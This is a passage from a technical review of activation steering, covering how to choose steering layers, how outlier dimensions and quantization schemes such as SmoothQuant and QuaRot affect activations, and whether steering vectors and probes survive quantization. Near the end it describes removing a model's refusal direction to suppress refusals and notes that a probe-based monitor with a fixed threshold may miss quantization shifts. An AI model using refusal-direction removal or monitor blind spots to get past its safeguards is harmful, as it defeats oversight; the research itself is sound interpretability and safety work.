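The layer with the highest $d'$ was sometimes a poor choice, which the medians don't show. In five of the 15 multiple-choice cases, steering there gave less than two-thirds of the possible improvement, and for sycophancy in Llama it made accuracy slightly worse. The test sets were also small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts for each behaviour.

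The researchers did not compare $d'$ with a fixed middle layer or a random choice. Neighbouring layers often steer about equally well, so a simpler rule might have achieved much of the same gain. Still, $d'$ requires no extra runs of the model, and trying three layers protects against a bad first choice.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that layers with high directional agreement at the end of the prompt tend to steer well, even when the steering vector is averaged over the response. A researcher can therefore use agreement at the end of the prompt to choose the layer and still build the vector from the response.

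### A score that favours variation

*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) chooses layers by nearly the opposite criterion. It standardizes the activations and treats the differences $\delta_i$ as a cloud of points. It then scores each layer by the length of the cloud's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the points, and steers at the layers with the longest trees.

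If the two groups keep the same means but every activation moves twice as far from its group's mean, the tree doubles in length and $d'$ halves, with the standardization held fixed. Layers where activations vary more within each group therefore score higher on TopoSteer and lower on $d'$.

The researchers tested five Llama and Qwen models on six personality traits, such as conscientiousness. The table shows their results averaged over the models, with each method choosing one layer. LayerNavigator, an earlier method, adds directional agreement to a discriminability score.

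| Choice of layer | Probability of the desired answer |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| Random | 76.6% |
| Discriminability | 76.5% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% |
| TopoSteer, with every difference scaled to length 1 | 79.2% |

The differences between methods are small. The scaled version leads because of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, where it reached 71.8% compared with 64.9% for the standard version. The paper reports 10 wins for TopoSteer over LayerNavigator in 15 comparisons with one, two or three layers, but this count uses the better of TopoSteer's two versions in each comparison. The standard version alone has seven wins, seven losses and a tie.

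The main results don't compare TopoSteer with a full sweep of layers, so they don't show how close it comes to the best choice of layers. They do include a method that learns from actual steering results which layers suit each input. That method averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer, which uses geometry alone. It took 16 minutes, only 8 more than TopoSteer.

Discriminability did no better than a random choice here, which seems to conflict with the success of $d'$ in the previous experiment, possibly because the two experiments set steering strength differently. Hundia and colleagues tuned it separately for each layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues added the difference in means without rescaling it. A layer can then look bad only because that vector is too short or too long for it. Comparing both scores with tuned strengths would test this explanation.

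Nguyen and colleagues also noted that the answer words in their datasets can distort directional agreement. The desired answer is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so each difference contains a component for the word itself, which points in opposite directions for the two answers. These components cancel in the average but remain in the individual differences.

Suppose the behaviour adds the same component of length 1 to every difference, and the word adds a perpendicular component of length 3. Directional agreement is then only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, even though the behaviour's component is consistent. The word doesn't change $d'$, because it is perpendicular to $v$. An outlier dimension that varies randomly between examples would lower agreement in the same way, which is a reason to prefer $d'$ or to standardize first.

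### Opposite signs

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) choose one direction for the whole model and project both groups' mean activations onto it at each layer. They steer every layer where one projection is positive and the other is negative. In Qwen2.5-7B, both projections were near zero in the early layers. They had opposite signs in the middle layers, and the separation weakened towards the end.

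This condition depends on where zero lies. Two groups with projections of −1 and 1 satisfy it, but two groups with projections of 10 and 12 don't, even though they are equally far apart. A dimension with a large, constant value could shift both groups' projections by the same amount and so exclude a layer that separates them well. Such a shift doesn't affect $d'$ or directional agreement, because the constant cancels in both.

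The combined method kept perplexity under the researchers' limit at every rotation angle in eight models, while two earlier rotation methods often exceeded it. But the combined method also preserves the length of activations exactly when it rotates them, and the earlier methods don't, so the main comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing layers.

### The best layer depends on the task

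Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied how the model responds to small changes in the steering vector. They took the loss $L(v)$, which is low when the steered model gives a high probability to a chosen first word of the desired response, and estimated its matrix of second derivatives:

$$H = \nabla_v^2 L(v)$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues are sharp directions, along which a small change in $v$ has a large and erratic effect. The effect is small and steadier along flat directions. The researchers projected each steering vector onto the flattest directions they had found, rescaled it to its original length and tested it at three layers for each model and task. The table shows the best of the three layers, with the share of inputs steered in the wrong direction in brackets.

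| Desired behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Correcting misconceptions | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Respectful replies | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

The best layers run from 8 to 21, or from 25% to 75% of the depth, and no single layer suits every task even within one model. The wrong-way rates are harder to interpret. The paper counts an input as going the wrong way if the steered model scores an undesired first word above the desired one. It doesn't subtract the difference between these scores without steering, so some of these inputs may have moved in the right direction but not far enough.

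When the researchers steered with only the sharp part of the vector, rescaled to full length, 53% to 100% of inputs went the wrong way. This part normally makes up 1–5% of the vector's squared length. Removing it improved free-text generation in all 25 conditions they tested. Measures such as $d'$, which use only the training activations, can't detect this problem because it depends on how later layers respond.

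For single-word facts, the best layers can be much later. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B towards particular answers in areas such as arithmetic and geography, and layers 22 to 24 of 26 worked best. Steering at the middle layer, 13, failed to redirect prompts about London towards Paris, but steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

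Billa chose the layer where the logit lens most often gave the correct answer. Steering there had at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect in four of five areas but only 0.1% in geography. The method suits tasks with a single correct next word, and two of the steering vectors came from only three or four examples of the target answer.

A vector added near the end of the network can raise a word's score almost directly, which probably explains why late layers work for these tasks. The same could be true of yes-or-no questions. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, the scaled version of TopoSteer chose layers 33 to 35, at the end of the network, and the desired answer had a probability of 85%, compared with 52% for LayerNavigator, which chose layers 21 to 23. But steering late layers might not make the model write more conscientiously.

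### Where to read and where to steer

A probe can read a property at a layer where steering does little to change it. Billa's probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose the two places separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For reading, they picked the layer where a difference-in-means probe had the highest AUROC. For steering, they gave the model a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. They steered only the transcript's tokens and measured

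$$\frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{without}}}{D_{\text{with}} - D_{\text{without}}}$$

where $D$ is the probability of "YES" minus that of "NO". The result is 0 if steering changes nothing, and 1 if the model judges the transcript as it would one that shows the behaviour. They chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

| Behaviour | Reading layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|
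| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

The two places coincide only for deception, where the choice of reading layer also mattered little, since the probe's AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to 20.

The test may favour early steering. The researchers added the vector at the transcript's tokens but read the answer at a later token, so the vector could affect the answer only if later attention blocks carried its effect there. A vector added near the last layer leaves few blocks to do this. Billa, by contrast, found that late layers worked best for changing the very next word. Part of the disagreement about depth could therefore come from the distance between the steered token and the measured word.

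A second model also rated responses to new kinds of prompts from 1 to 10. Steering at the chosen layers changed the ratings for deception and high-stakes content only slightly. For sycophancy, the difference-in-means vector at normal strength raised the rating from about 1 to over 9, but it moved the model's own judgement in the opposite direction and made the text much less coherent. These results support searching separately for reading and steering layers, and the search for steering layers should measure the behaviour that steering is meant to change.

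### Entropy and massive activations as predictors

None of these studies tests whether matrix entropy or massive activations predict steering success. The curvature study provides weak evidence that entropy doesn't matter much. Its layers all lie between 25% and 79% of model depth, within the range that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe as compressed, yet the best layer differed between tasks in the same model. As with probes, the entropy curve is nearly fixed, so it can't explain that difference.

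The steering paper *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering* (2025) measures matrix entropy across the final tokens of many prompts, rather than across the tokens within one prompt. For prompts with worked examples, it finds that entropy peaks in the intermediate layers. Like the peak in intrinsic dimension, this peak is compatible with a collapse within each prompt.

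The weak results for intrinsic dimension also give little support to the idea that compression helps steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that lower dimension was associated with slightly better steering for personality traits, but worse steering for truthfulness and safety questions. After they removed differences between layers, the overall correlation was only 0.07.

Sharp directions seem to be distinct from outlier dimensions. Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 along which activations varied most on ordinary text, though only in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 21. The two sets overlapped about as little as random ones would. Outlier dimensions tend to dominate the directions of highest variance, so they are probably not why these steering vectors are erratic.

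Xu, Abaimov and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim about the compressed region. In *Steering in the Shadows*, they report that later computation amplifies small changes made in a region they link to compression valleys. That doesn't by itself make a layer a good place to steer, since the sharp directions also have large effects and often steer the model the wrong way.

Researchers could test whether the start of compression affects steering by steering the last token at each of the first dozen layers of Qwen3-8B, with the strength set as a fraction of the length of that token's activation vector. In this model, massive activations, and therefore compression, should begin at layer 7. A sudden change in the steering effect at that layer would suggest that compression matters, while a smooth curve across layers would suggest that it doesn't.

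Repeating this in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where massive activations appear at layers 2 and 4, would separate the effect of compression from that of depth. Hundia and colleagues start their sweeps at layer 10, and Azizi and colleagues start theirs at layers 7 to 10. Massive activations have usually appeared by then, so these sweeps can't be used to separate the two effects.

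## What quantization engineers do about outliers, and what follows for directions

Outliers make it difficult to run a language model with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Some of the methods engineers use to deal with them change the coordinates of the activations, so a steering vector or probe from the original model must be converted to the new coordinates before it can be used.

### Fifteen levels for every value

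A common 4-bit quantizer has 15 levels, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. It chooses a step $\Delta$ so that the largest value lands on level 7 or −7, and rounds every other value to the nearest multiple of the step:

$$\hat x_j = \Delta\,\mathrm{round}(x_j/\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{7}$$

If the largest value is 700, the step is 100, and every value under 50 rounds to zero. If the other values are all around 10, they all become zero. Steering that adds 20 to one of them raises it to about 30, which also rounds to zero, so the next matrix multiplication receives the same input in that dimension as it would without steering.

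Quantization methods usually round the inputs of matrix multiplications and leave the residual stream in 16 bits. Many of these inputs come straight from RMSNorm, which doesn't solve the outlier problem because it shrinks large and small values by the same factor, and the rounding step shrinks with them.

The damage also depends on which values share a step. If each token has its own step, a massive activation on the first token affects only that token's rounding and does little damage there. In LLaMA2-7B, the values 2,622 and 1,547 on one token would round to 2,622 and 1,498, which rotates the vector by less than one degree. But a dimension that is large on every token makes every token's step too coarse.

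In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared ways of rounding OPT-66B's activations to 8 bits. With 16-bit activations, the model's average accuracy on four tests was 69.5%. With 8-bit activations, it was 33.1% using one step size for the whole matrix, 32.9% using one per token, and 69.4% using one per dimension.

Fast hardware can't use a separate step for each dimension, because a matrix multiplication sums products over all dimensions. A token's step is the same for every product in the sum, so the hardware can multiply by it once at the end. With a different step for each dimension, the hardware would have to multiply inside the sum, which would interrupt the fast integer arithmetic.

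### Extra precision for a few dimensions

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, split each matrix multiplication in two. Let $O$ be the set of dimensions in which at least one token has a value above 6.0. Then

$$\sum_j x_j W_{jk} \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \in O} x_j W_{jk}}_{\text{16 bits}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \notin O} \hat x_j \hat W_{jk}}_{\text{8 bits}}$$

In models with up to 13 billion parameters, $O$ had at most seven dimensions, so more than 99.9% of the values stayed in 8 bits. The 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision. Ordinary 8-bit rounding with one step size per matrix raised it to 19.08, higher than that of a model half its size under the same rounding. LLM.int8() kept it at 12.45.

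The rule for $O$ is broader than the earlier criterion for outlier dimensions, because a single token is enough to put a dimension in $O$. As in the earlier example, a first token with massive activations can have values of 57 and 29 after RMSNorm. LLM.int8() would therefore protect those dimensions too, unless RMSNorm's learned constants shrink the values below 6.0.

The main drawback of splitting the multiplication is speed. Xiao and colleagues note that it is hard to do efficiently on hardware accelerators. Two 4-bit methods, Atom and QUIK, also keep outlier dimensions at high precision, but they identify those dimensions in advance.

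LLM.int8() is the simplest case for steering and probing because it introduces only rounding errors and doesn't change the coordinates. Steering vectors, probe weights and lists of named dimensions therefore all remain valid.

### Moving scale into the weights

Dividing a dimension's activations by 16 and multiplying the matching weights by 16 leaves every product unchanged. SmoothQuant uses this to make the activations easier to round. For each dimension, it chooses a factor

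$$s_j = \frac{(\max |X_j|)^{a}}{(\max |W_j|)^{1-a}}$$

where $X_j$ contains the activations in dimension $j$, taken from 512 sample sentences, and $W_j$ contains the matching weights. It then divides the activations by $s_j$ and multiplies the weights by it. Xiao and colleagues used $a = 0.5$ for the OPT and BLOOM models and 0.75 for GLM-130B, which has larger outliers.

Suppose the largest activation is 64 in an outlier dimension and 1 in an ordinary one, while the weights in both reach 0.25. With $a = 0.5$, SmoothQuant divides the activations by 16 and 2 respectively, so the largest become 4 and 0.5. At 8 bits, this increases the number of levels in the ordinary dimension from two to 16 on each side of zero. At 4 bits, the ordinary dimension has only one level on each side even after this scaling, which helps to explain why SmoothQuant is mainly an 8-bit method. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*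 (2025) describes 8-bit SmoothQuant as causing no loss of accuracy.

The factor applies to all tokens, so it suits a dimension that is large on every token. If a dimension is large only on the first token, dividing by the factor would also shrink its small values on all the other tokens. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) describes separate remedies for massive activations. Olive rounds them separately from the other values, and PrefixQuant groups the tokens that contain them.

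In Llama-type models, engineers can fold the division into RMSNorm's learned constants, as *SmoothQuant+* (2023) describes for Code Llama. The scaling then affects only the normalized input to the next matrix. The residual stream keeps its original coordinates, so a steering vector or probe for it needs no correction.

A probe that reads the normalized input does need one. If the new input is $x'_j = x_j/s_j$, then

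$$w \cdot x = \sum_j (s_j w_j)\, x'_j$$

so each probe weight must be multiplied by $s_j$, while each entry of a steering vector for that input must be divided by $s_j$. Without the correction, the outlier dimension in the example would count for a sixteenth of what it should.

### Rotating the residual stream

Another remedy spreads each large value over all dimensions. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which preserves lengths and angles. $Q$ is a Hadamard matrix with random signs, whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt d$.

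For example, a vector might have 4,096 entries, one of them 700 and the others random with a standard deviation of 10. Before rotation, the 4-bit step is 100, so practically every other entry rounds to zero. The rotation spreads the 700 across all the entries, adding 10.9 or −10.9 to each ($700/\sqrt{4096} \approx 10.9$). The largest entry is then typically about 47 and the step about 7, so only entries below about 3.4 in magnitude round to zero.

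The model's output doesn't change, because RMSNorm depends on a vector only through its direction and the number of entries:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qh) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$$

The rotation requires RMSNorm to have no learned constants, so the researchers first absorb them into the next weight matrix. They then multiply every matrix that reads from the residual stream by $Q^\top$ on its input side, and every matrix that writes to it by $Q$ on its output side. They do this once, before the model runs. The idea comes from *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking models. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that, for a whole block, rotated input produces rotated output and the attention scores stay the same.

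Some large values occur inside the blocks, where $Q$ doesn't apply. QuaRot applies further Hadamard rotations there while the model runs, for example before the last matrix of each feed-forward block and to the queries and keys of each head.

With weights, activations, and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, LLaMA2-70B kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tests, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.47. No dimension needed extra precision. At 6 and 8 bits, even plain rounding caused no measured loss.

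Later methods learn the transformation from data. According to *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, SpinQuant learns rotations, while FlatQuant learns transformations that don't have to preserve lengths, with a separate one for each matrix multiplication.

### Converting steering vectors and probes

If the new activation is $h' = Qh$, then

$$Q(h + \alpha v) = h' + \alpha\,Qv, \qquad w \cdot h = (Qw) \cdot h'$$

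The steering vector becomes $Qv$, the probe becomes $Qw$, and the coefficient $\alpha$ and the constant $b$ stay the same. Nothing is lost apart from rounding. Ashkboos and colleagues write activations as rows and multiply by $Q$ on the right, so their $Q$ is the transpose of the one here. Mixing up the two conventions would produce an essentially unrelated direction.

For any invertible transformation $x' = Ax$, the steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$ and the probe $w$ becomes $(A^{-1})^\top w$. The two rules are the same only if $A$ is orthogonal.

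| Method | What it transforms | Steering vector there | Probe there |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | Nothing | $v$ | $w$ |
| SmoothQuant | Inputs of matrices | $v_j / s_j$ | $s_j w_j$ |
| QuaRot | Residual stream | $Qv$ | $Qw$ |
| FlatQuant | Inputs of matrices | $Av$ | $(A^{-1})^\top w$ |

Older models such as GPT-2, OPT and Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of a vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction treats the direction whose entries are all equal differently from every other direction. LayerNorm therefore doesn't commute with every rotation. *SliceGPT* moves the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices and uses RMSNorm instead. The residual stream then loses its component along the all-equal direction. The model never used that component, but a probe might have, in which case the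 probe's score would change.

Rotation removes outlier dimensions but leaves much of the geometry unchanged. The singular values of a prompt's token matrix stay the same, so its matrix entropy does too, and a rotated model has the same compression valley as the original. The first token's vector stays just as long, although it may no longer have any entry large enough to count as a massive activation. Cosine similarities don't change either, so if an outlier dimension made all vectors look alike, they still look alike after rotation, but the cause can no longer be seen in a single coordinate.

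Rotation causes a problem for standardized probes. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 100, the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, and all are uncorrelated. After a Hadamard rotation, every dimension has a standard deviation of about 1.9. Dividing every dimension by 1.9 doesn't reduce the old outlier's dominance, so a probe with an L2 penalty will favour it again. It is better to undo the rotation before standardizing, or to convert a probe from the original model.

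A mask that selects specific dimensions doesn't select the same directions in the rotated coordinates. Dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2B, which Roh and colleagues selected for steering, becomes a direction whose 2,304 entries are each 1/48 or −1/48. Researchers can still apply the mask in the original coordinates and rotate the resulting vector. But if they look for the largest dimensions in the rotated model, they will find different directions, or no dimensions that stand out.

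### Models with fewer outliers

Changing the architecture before training can prevent some outliers from forming. An and colleagues trace outliers to the softmax in attention and argue that these outliers let a head scale down its own output. One of their variants does this scaling directly, using a learned factor that depends on the context. They report that removing outliers through the architecture made training converge faster and the models easier to compress. This is consistent with the earlier training runs in which Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations with almost no effect on perplexity.

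These changes don't yet remove the need for the other remedies. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS have no massive activations but still have outlier dimensions. Raman and colleagues found that outlier dimensions first emerge in the normalization step, whose learned constants add more. Limiting the values in the residual stream wouldn't necessarily prevent these dimensions from emerging.

A model trained this way also has different weights, and no known matrix converts the old model's directions to the new one's, so researchers have to collect new activations and rebuild their vectors and probes.

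Raman and colleagues suggest removing massive activations from trained models instead. When they zeroed the large values just before the last matrix of the feed-forward block, LLaMA2-13B's perplexity rose only from 4.355 to 4.371. Zeroing the large values just after that matrix raised it above one million. These results are hard to reconcile, because the matrix produces the second set of values from the first. The first result also conflicts with the ablations described earlier, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

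### What four-bit rounding removes

Engineers usually judge a quantized model by its perplexity. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested what it misses. Their three tasks use random tokens, so knowledge of language can't help. In the induction task, the model sees a token for the second time and must repeat the token that followed it the first time. A second task tests the same kind of copying over a longer span. In the retrieval task, the model must recall the value paired with a given key.

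They first rounded the residual stream at a single block. The table shows the median share of the original accuracy that remained on induction and retrieval across four model families. Copying over a longer span gave nearly the same results as induction.

| Change to the residual stream | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 68.1% | 27.2% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 0.1% | 0.0% |
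| Random noise as large as the 3-bit error | 68.1% | 21.9% |
| The 3-bit error with random signs | 69.5% | 18.8% |
| Rounding to 3 bits after a rotation | 98.0% | 69.4% |

Errors of the same size did far less damage when their signs were random. Rounding a small value to zero produces an error of $-h_j$, which always cancels the signal. If a probe reads only dimensions that round to zero, its score becomes $b$ for every prompt. Errors with random signs would partly cancel each other in the probe's sum and leave the signal in place.

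The researchers kept the first position's huge activation in the computation but left it out of all their statistics. Keeping it matters little when each token has its own quantization step. When they used one step for the whole matrix, induction accuracy fell to zero even at 8 bits, and they attribute part of the damage to the first position. Rotation with this shared step restored 99.7% of the accuracy at 8 bits but none at 4 bits. Rotation with one step per token kept 99.7% at 4 bits. The shared step probably failed at 4 bits because rotation doesn't shorten the first token's vector, which still sets the step for all the other tokens.

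They then rounded every matrix input in several models with QuaRot's rotation, as engineers do in practice. With settings tuned for perplexity, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10–23%. Perplexity and accuracy are on different scales, so those percentages aren't directly comparable, and comparing settings with similar perplexity is more convincing.

| Model | Activations | Perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
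|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Full precision | 7.81 | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 bits, rotated | 8.84 | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random noise of the same power | 8.94 | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Full precision | 9.39 | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 bits, rotated, largest values clipped | 14.19 | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 bits, not rotated | 14.98 | 12.5% |

Perplexity still predicted which of two settings for the same model would lose more factual accuracy in 33 of 34 pairs. Qwen3-1.7B was also the only one of four models in which leaving out the rotation clearly reduced factual accuracy more than perplexity suggested. The lost answers were mostly obscure. Three of the four models lost 43–51% of the answers that none of the other models knew, but only 6–9% of those that all the others knew.

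A vector's crest factor, its largest value divided by its root-mean-square value, helps show when rounding will delete signal. At a crest factor of 28, 4-bit rounding sets everything smaller than twice the root-mean-square value to zero, while at 3.7 it does this only to values below about a quarter of the root-mean-square. Crest factors averaged 7.5 to 47 in the unrotated models and 3.5 to 3.9 in the fully rotated ones. At the input to the last feed-forward matrix, rotation reduced the share of values that rounded to zero from 93–98% to 19–22%.

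QuaRot's code can't rotate vectors of some sizes as a whole, and ten of 42 popular open models use at least one of these sizes. One workaround is to split the vector into smaller blocks and rotate each separately. In Qwen3-4B, this left a crest factor (the largest magnitude divided by the root mean square) of 7.0 at one matrix input. A full-size Hadamard matrix reduced it to 3.9 and cut the loss in TriviaQA accuracy from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The rule for converting directions works for both kinds of rotation, as long as it is applied with the matrix the model uses.

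The retrieval task was a poor guide to practical performance. It ranked only 27 of the 34 pairs correctly, and its scores didn't reflect the improvement from the full-size rotation. Training a rotation to lower perplexity in Qwen3-4B reduced retrieval by 6.2 points but raised TriviaQA accuracy by 2.6. Someone who wants to know whether a probe or steering vector still works should therefore test it directly.

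### Arithmetic and meaning

Rotating a model removes its outlier dimensions without changing its outputs, so an outlier dimension's direction works just as well when it is spread over thousands of coordinates. The direction still matters. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, perplexity rose by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% when they zeroed the same number of random dimensions.

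A dimension's size is also an imperfect guide to how sensitive the model is to changes in it. Sathyanarayanan and Xu estimated how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in each dimension. Across dimensions, this sensitivity had almost no correlation with size (median rank correlation −0.05). Still, the 64 most sensitive dimensions and the 64 largest shared 27% of their members, compared with about 3% expected by chance in a model with 2,048 dimensions. Zeroing a large dimension can do great damage even if its sensitivity is low, because zeroing is a very large change.

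None of these experiments shows what the outliers represent. Perplexity and accuracy measure how well the model works, and the random-token tasks exclude meaning by design. Sathyanarayanan and Xu provide the closest evidence by applying sparse autoencoders to the rounded residual stream. Without rotation, 4-bit rounding lowered the features' activations by about 2.3% overall, while noise of the same size raised them by 2.2%. A probe's scores could shift in a similar way, and a monitor with a fixed threshold would not account for the change.

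The researchers also tried to repair rotated 4-bit models with something close to a steering vector. They averaged the difference between the original and the rounded activations after one layer and added the average back. Retrieval didn't improve, so a constant shift at that layer doesn't explain the damage to retrieval.

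## Do steering vectors and monitors survive quantization?

Steering vectors and probes mostly keep working after a model is quantized to 8 or 4 bits. Fine-tuning is a much greater risk to probes. But the evidence covers the easier cases. Most experiments quantize only the weights, and most read or steer tokens that rarely carry massive activations. The usual measures of success, cosine similarity and AUROC, are also easy to misread.

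### Steering at matched effect

Bhandari and Wade steered the sentiment of three models in 16 bits, INT8 and NF4. A quantized model might need a stronger push for the same effect, and stronger pushes do more damage, so they didn't compare the versions at the same coefficient. Instead, they found the strength $\alpha^*$ at which each version reached the same change in sentiment. They then measured accuracy $A$ on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, with and without steering:

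$$\text{cost} = A(0) - A(\alpha^*)$$

The table gives the cost of steering in the quantized model minus the cost in the 16-bit model, with 90% confidence intervals. A positive number means that quantization increased this cost.

| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to 0.016) | 0.014 (−0.016 to 0.043) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012 (−0.039 to 0.063) | 0.012 (−0.055 to 0.079) |
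| Mistral-7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to 0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| Pooled | −0.010 (−0.026 to 0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to 0.033) |

Bhandari and Wade decided beforehand to treat the costs as equivalent if the whole interval lay between −0.03 and 0.03. The pooled INT8 result meets this standard, but the pooled NF4 result is inconclusive. The steering strength needed under quantization was 0.74 to 1.12 times the original, with no consistent increase or decrease.

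Steering appears to reduce Mistral's accuracy less under NF4, probably because the model had less accuracy left to lose. Before any steering, its GSM8K accuracy was 0.545 in 16 bits, 0.480 in INT8 and 0.365 in NF4. Steering lowered the 16-bit models' accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.05, so for Mistral, number format affected accuracy far more than steering did. The other models, including Gemma-2-9B, lost two to five points under NF4.

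Their experiment on reasoning length, described earlier, did not give a usable comparison of side effects, because the matching rule used the largest effect as its reference, and in three of the four models the largest effect was the collapse to empty output. But the steering strengths at which outputs ran on or collapsed were about the same at all three precisions.

Each version of a model used a steering vector built from its own activations on the same pairs of examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vector built before quantization still works afterward. The INT8 vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and the NF4 vectors 0.945 to 0.990. The lowest similarity, 0.945, was in Llama and corresponds to an angle of 19 degrees.

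### Reusing a full-precision vector

In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) tested this by steering Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B away from toxic language. One method used the difference in mean activations between 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments. Another paired clusters of toxic activations with clusters of harmless ones using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the pairs are as close as possible overall. This method steered each token with a mixture of 32 vectors, weighted towards the clusters nearest to it.

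Makarov compared vectors carried over from the 16-bit model with vectors rebuilt in the NF4 model. With both methods, the carried-over vectors did not leave significantly more toxicity than the rebuilt ones. The 95% intervals allow for some extra toxicity, up to 14% of what remains after steering with the difference in means. In Gemma at strength 3, the difference in means reduced the average toxicity score from 0.167 to 0.025, so 14% more would add about 0.0035. Quantizing to NF4 made unsteered Granite 12% more toxic, which is a larger absolute increase.

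Makarov left out the first token when building the vectors. In Granite, that token's activation had a typical length of 4,146 halfway through the model, compared with 14.4 for other tokens, so it would have dominated the token-level difference in means. With it included, comparing precisions might mostly have measured how quantization changes that one token.

Earlier evidence on refusal also suggests that steering directions survive quantization. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. This direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and adding it makes the model refuse. LLM.int8() and AWQ, which rounds only the weights, did not change the best layer and token position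 for the direction. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, changed the layer, the position or both in four of five cases.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tested the refusal direction of a full-precision model on quantized copies. Removing that direction from the activations suppressed much of the refusal at every precision. Varshney scored the 45,000 outputs by matching phrases such as "I'm sorry", and withholds the exact rates because nobody has checked that method against human judgement.

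### How similar two vectors are by chance

Two steering vectors from the same unquantized model can have a cosine similarity of 0.98 if they come from different prompts. Varshney derives the expected difference.

Suppose the activations of each class have variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean in each of $d$ dimensions, and the two means are a distance $\delta$ apart. With $n$ prompts per class, we can split each class at random into halves and compute one difference in means from each half. An average over $n/2$ prompts has an error variance of $2\sigma^2/n$ in each dimension, so the difference between two such averages has an error variance of $4\sigma^2/n$.

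Call the two estimates $v_a$ and $v_b$. Their errors are independent, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[v_a \cdot v_b] = \delta^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert v_a\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert v_b\rVert^2 = \delta^2 + \frac{4d\sigma^2}{n}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

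In simulations, the formula was off by at most 0.0015. If the two vectors are each built from $n$ separate prompts per class instead of $n/2$, the 4 in the formula becomes a 2.

The quantity $\kappa$ is $2n$ times the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai used to predict steering success. Outlier dimensions can reduce it sharply. Suppose 4,096 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 and $\kappa$ is 100, so the expected similarity is 0.96. If one dimension that doesn't separate the classes has a standard deviation of 100 instead, the total variance rises from 4,096 to about 14,100. Even before quantization, $\kappa$ then falls to 29 and the expected similarity drops to 0.88.

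Varshney measured $\rho$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Across six layers, $\rho$ ranged from 33 to 61, which gives an expected similarity of 0.978 to 0.994. The similarities between actual halves agreed with the formula to within 0.001.

Varshney tested whether quantization rotates the refusal direction by re-estimating it in simulated INT8 and INT4 copies of the model, with 89 prompts per class. Because quantization can make the estimate noisier without rotating the true direction, the baseline was the average similarity between directions estimated from random halves of the prompts within the same quantized copy.

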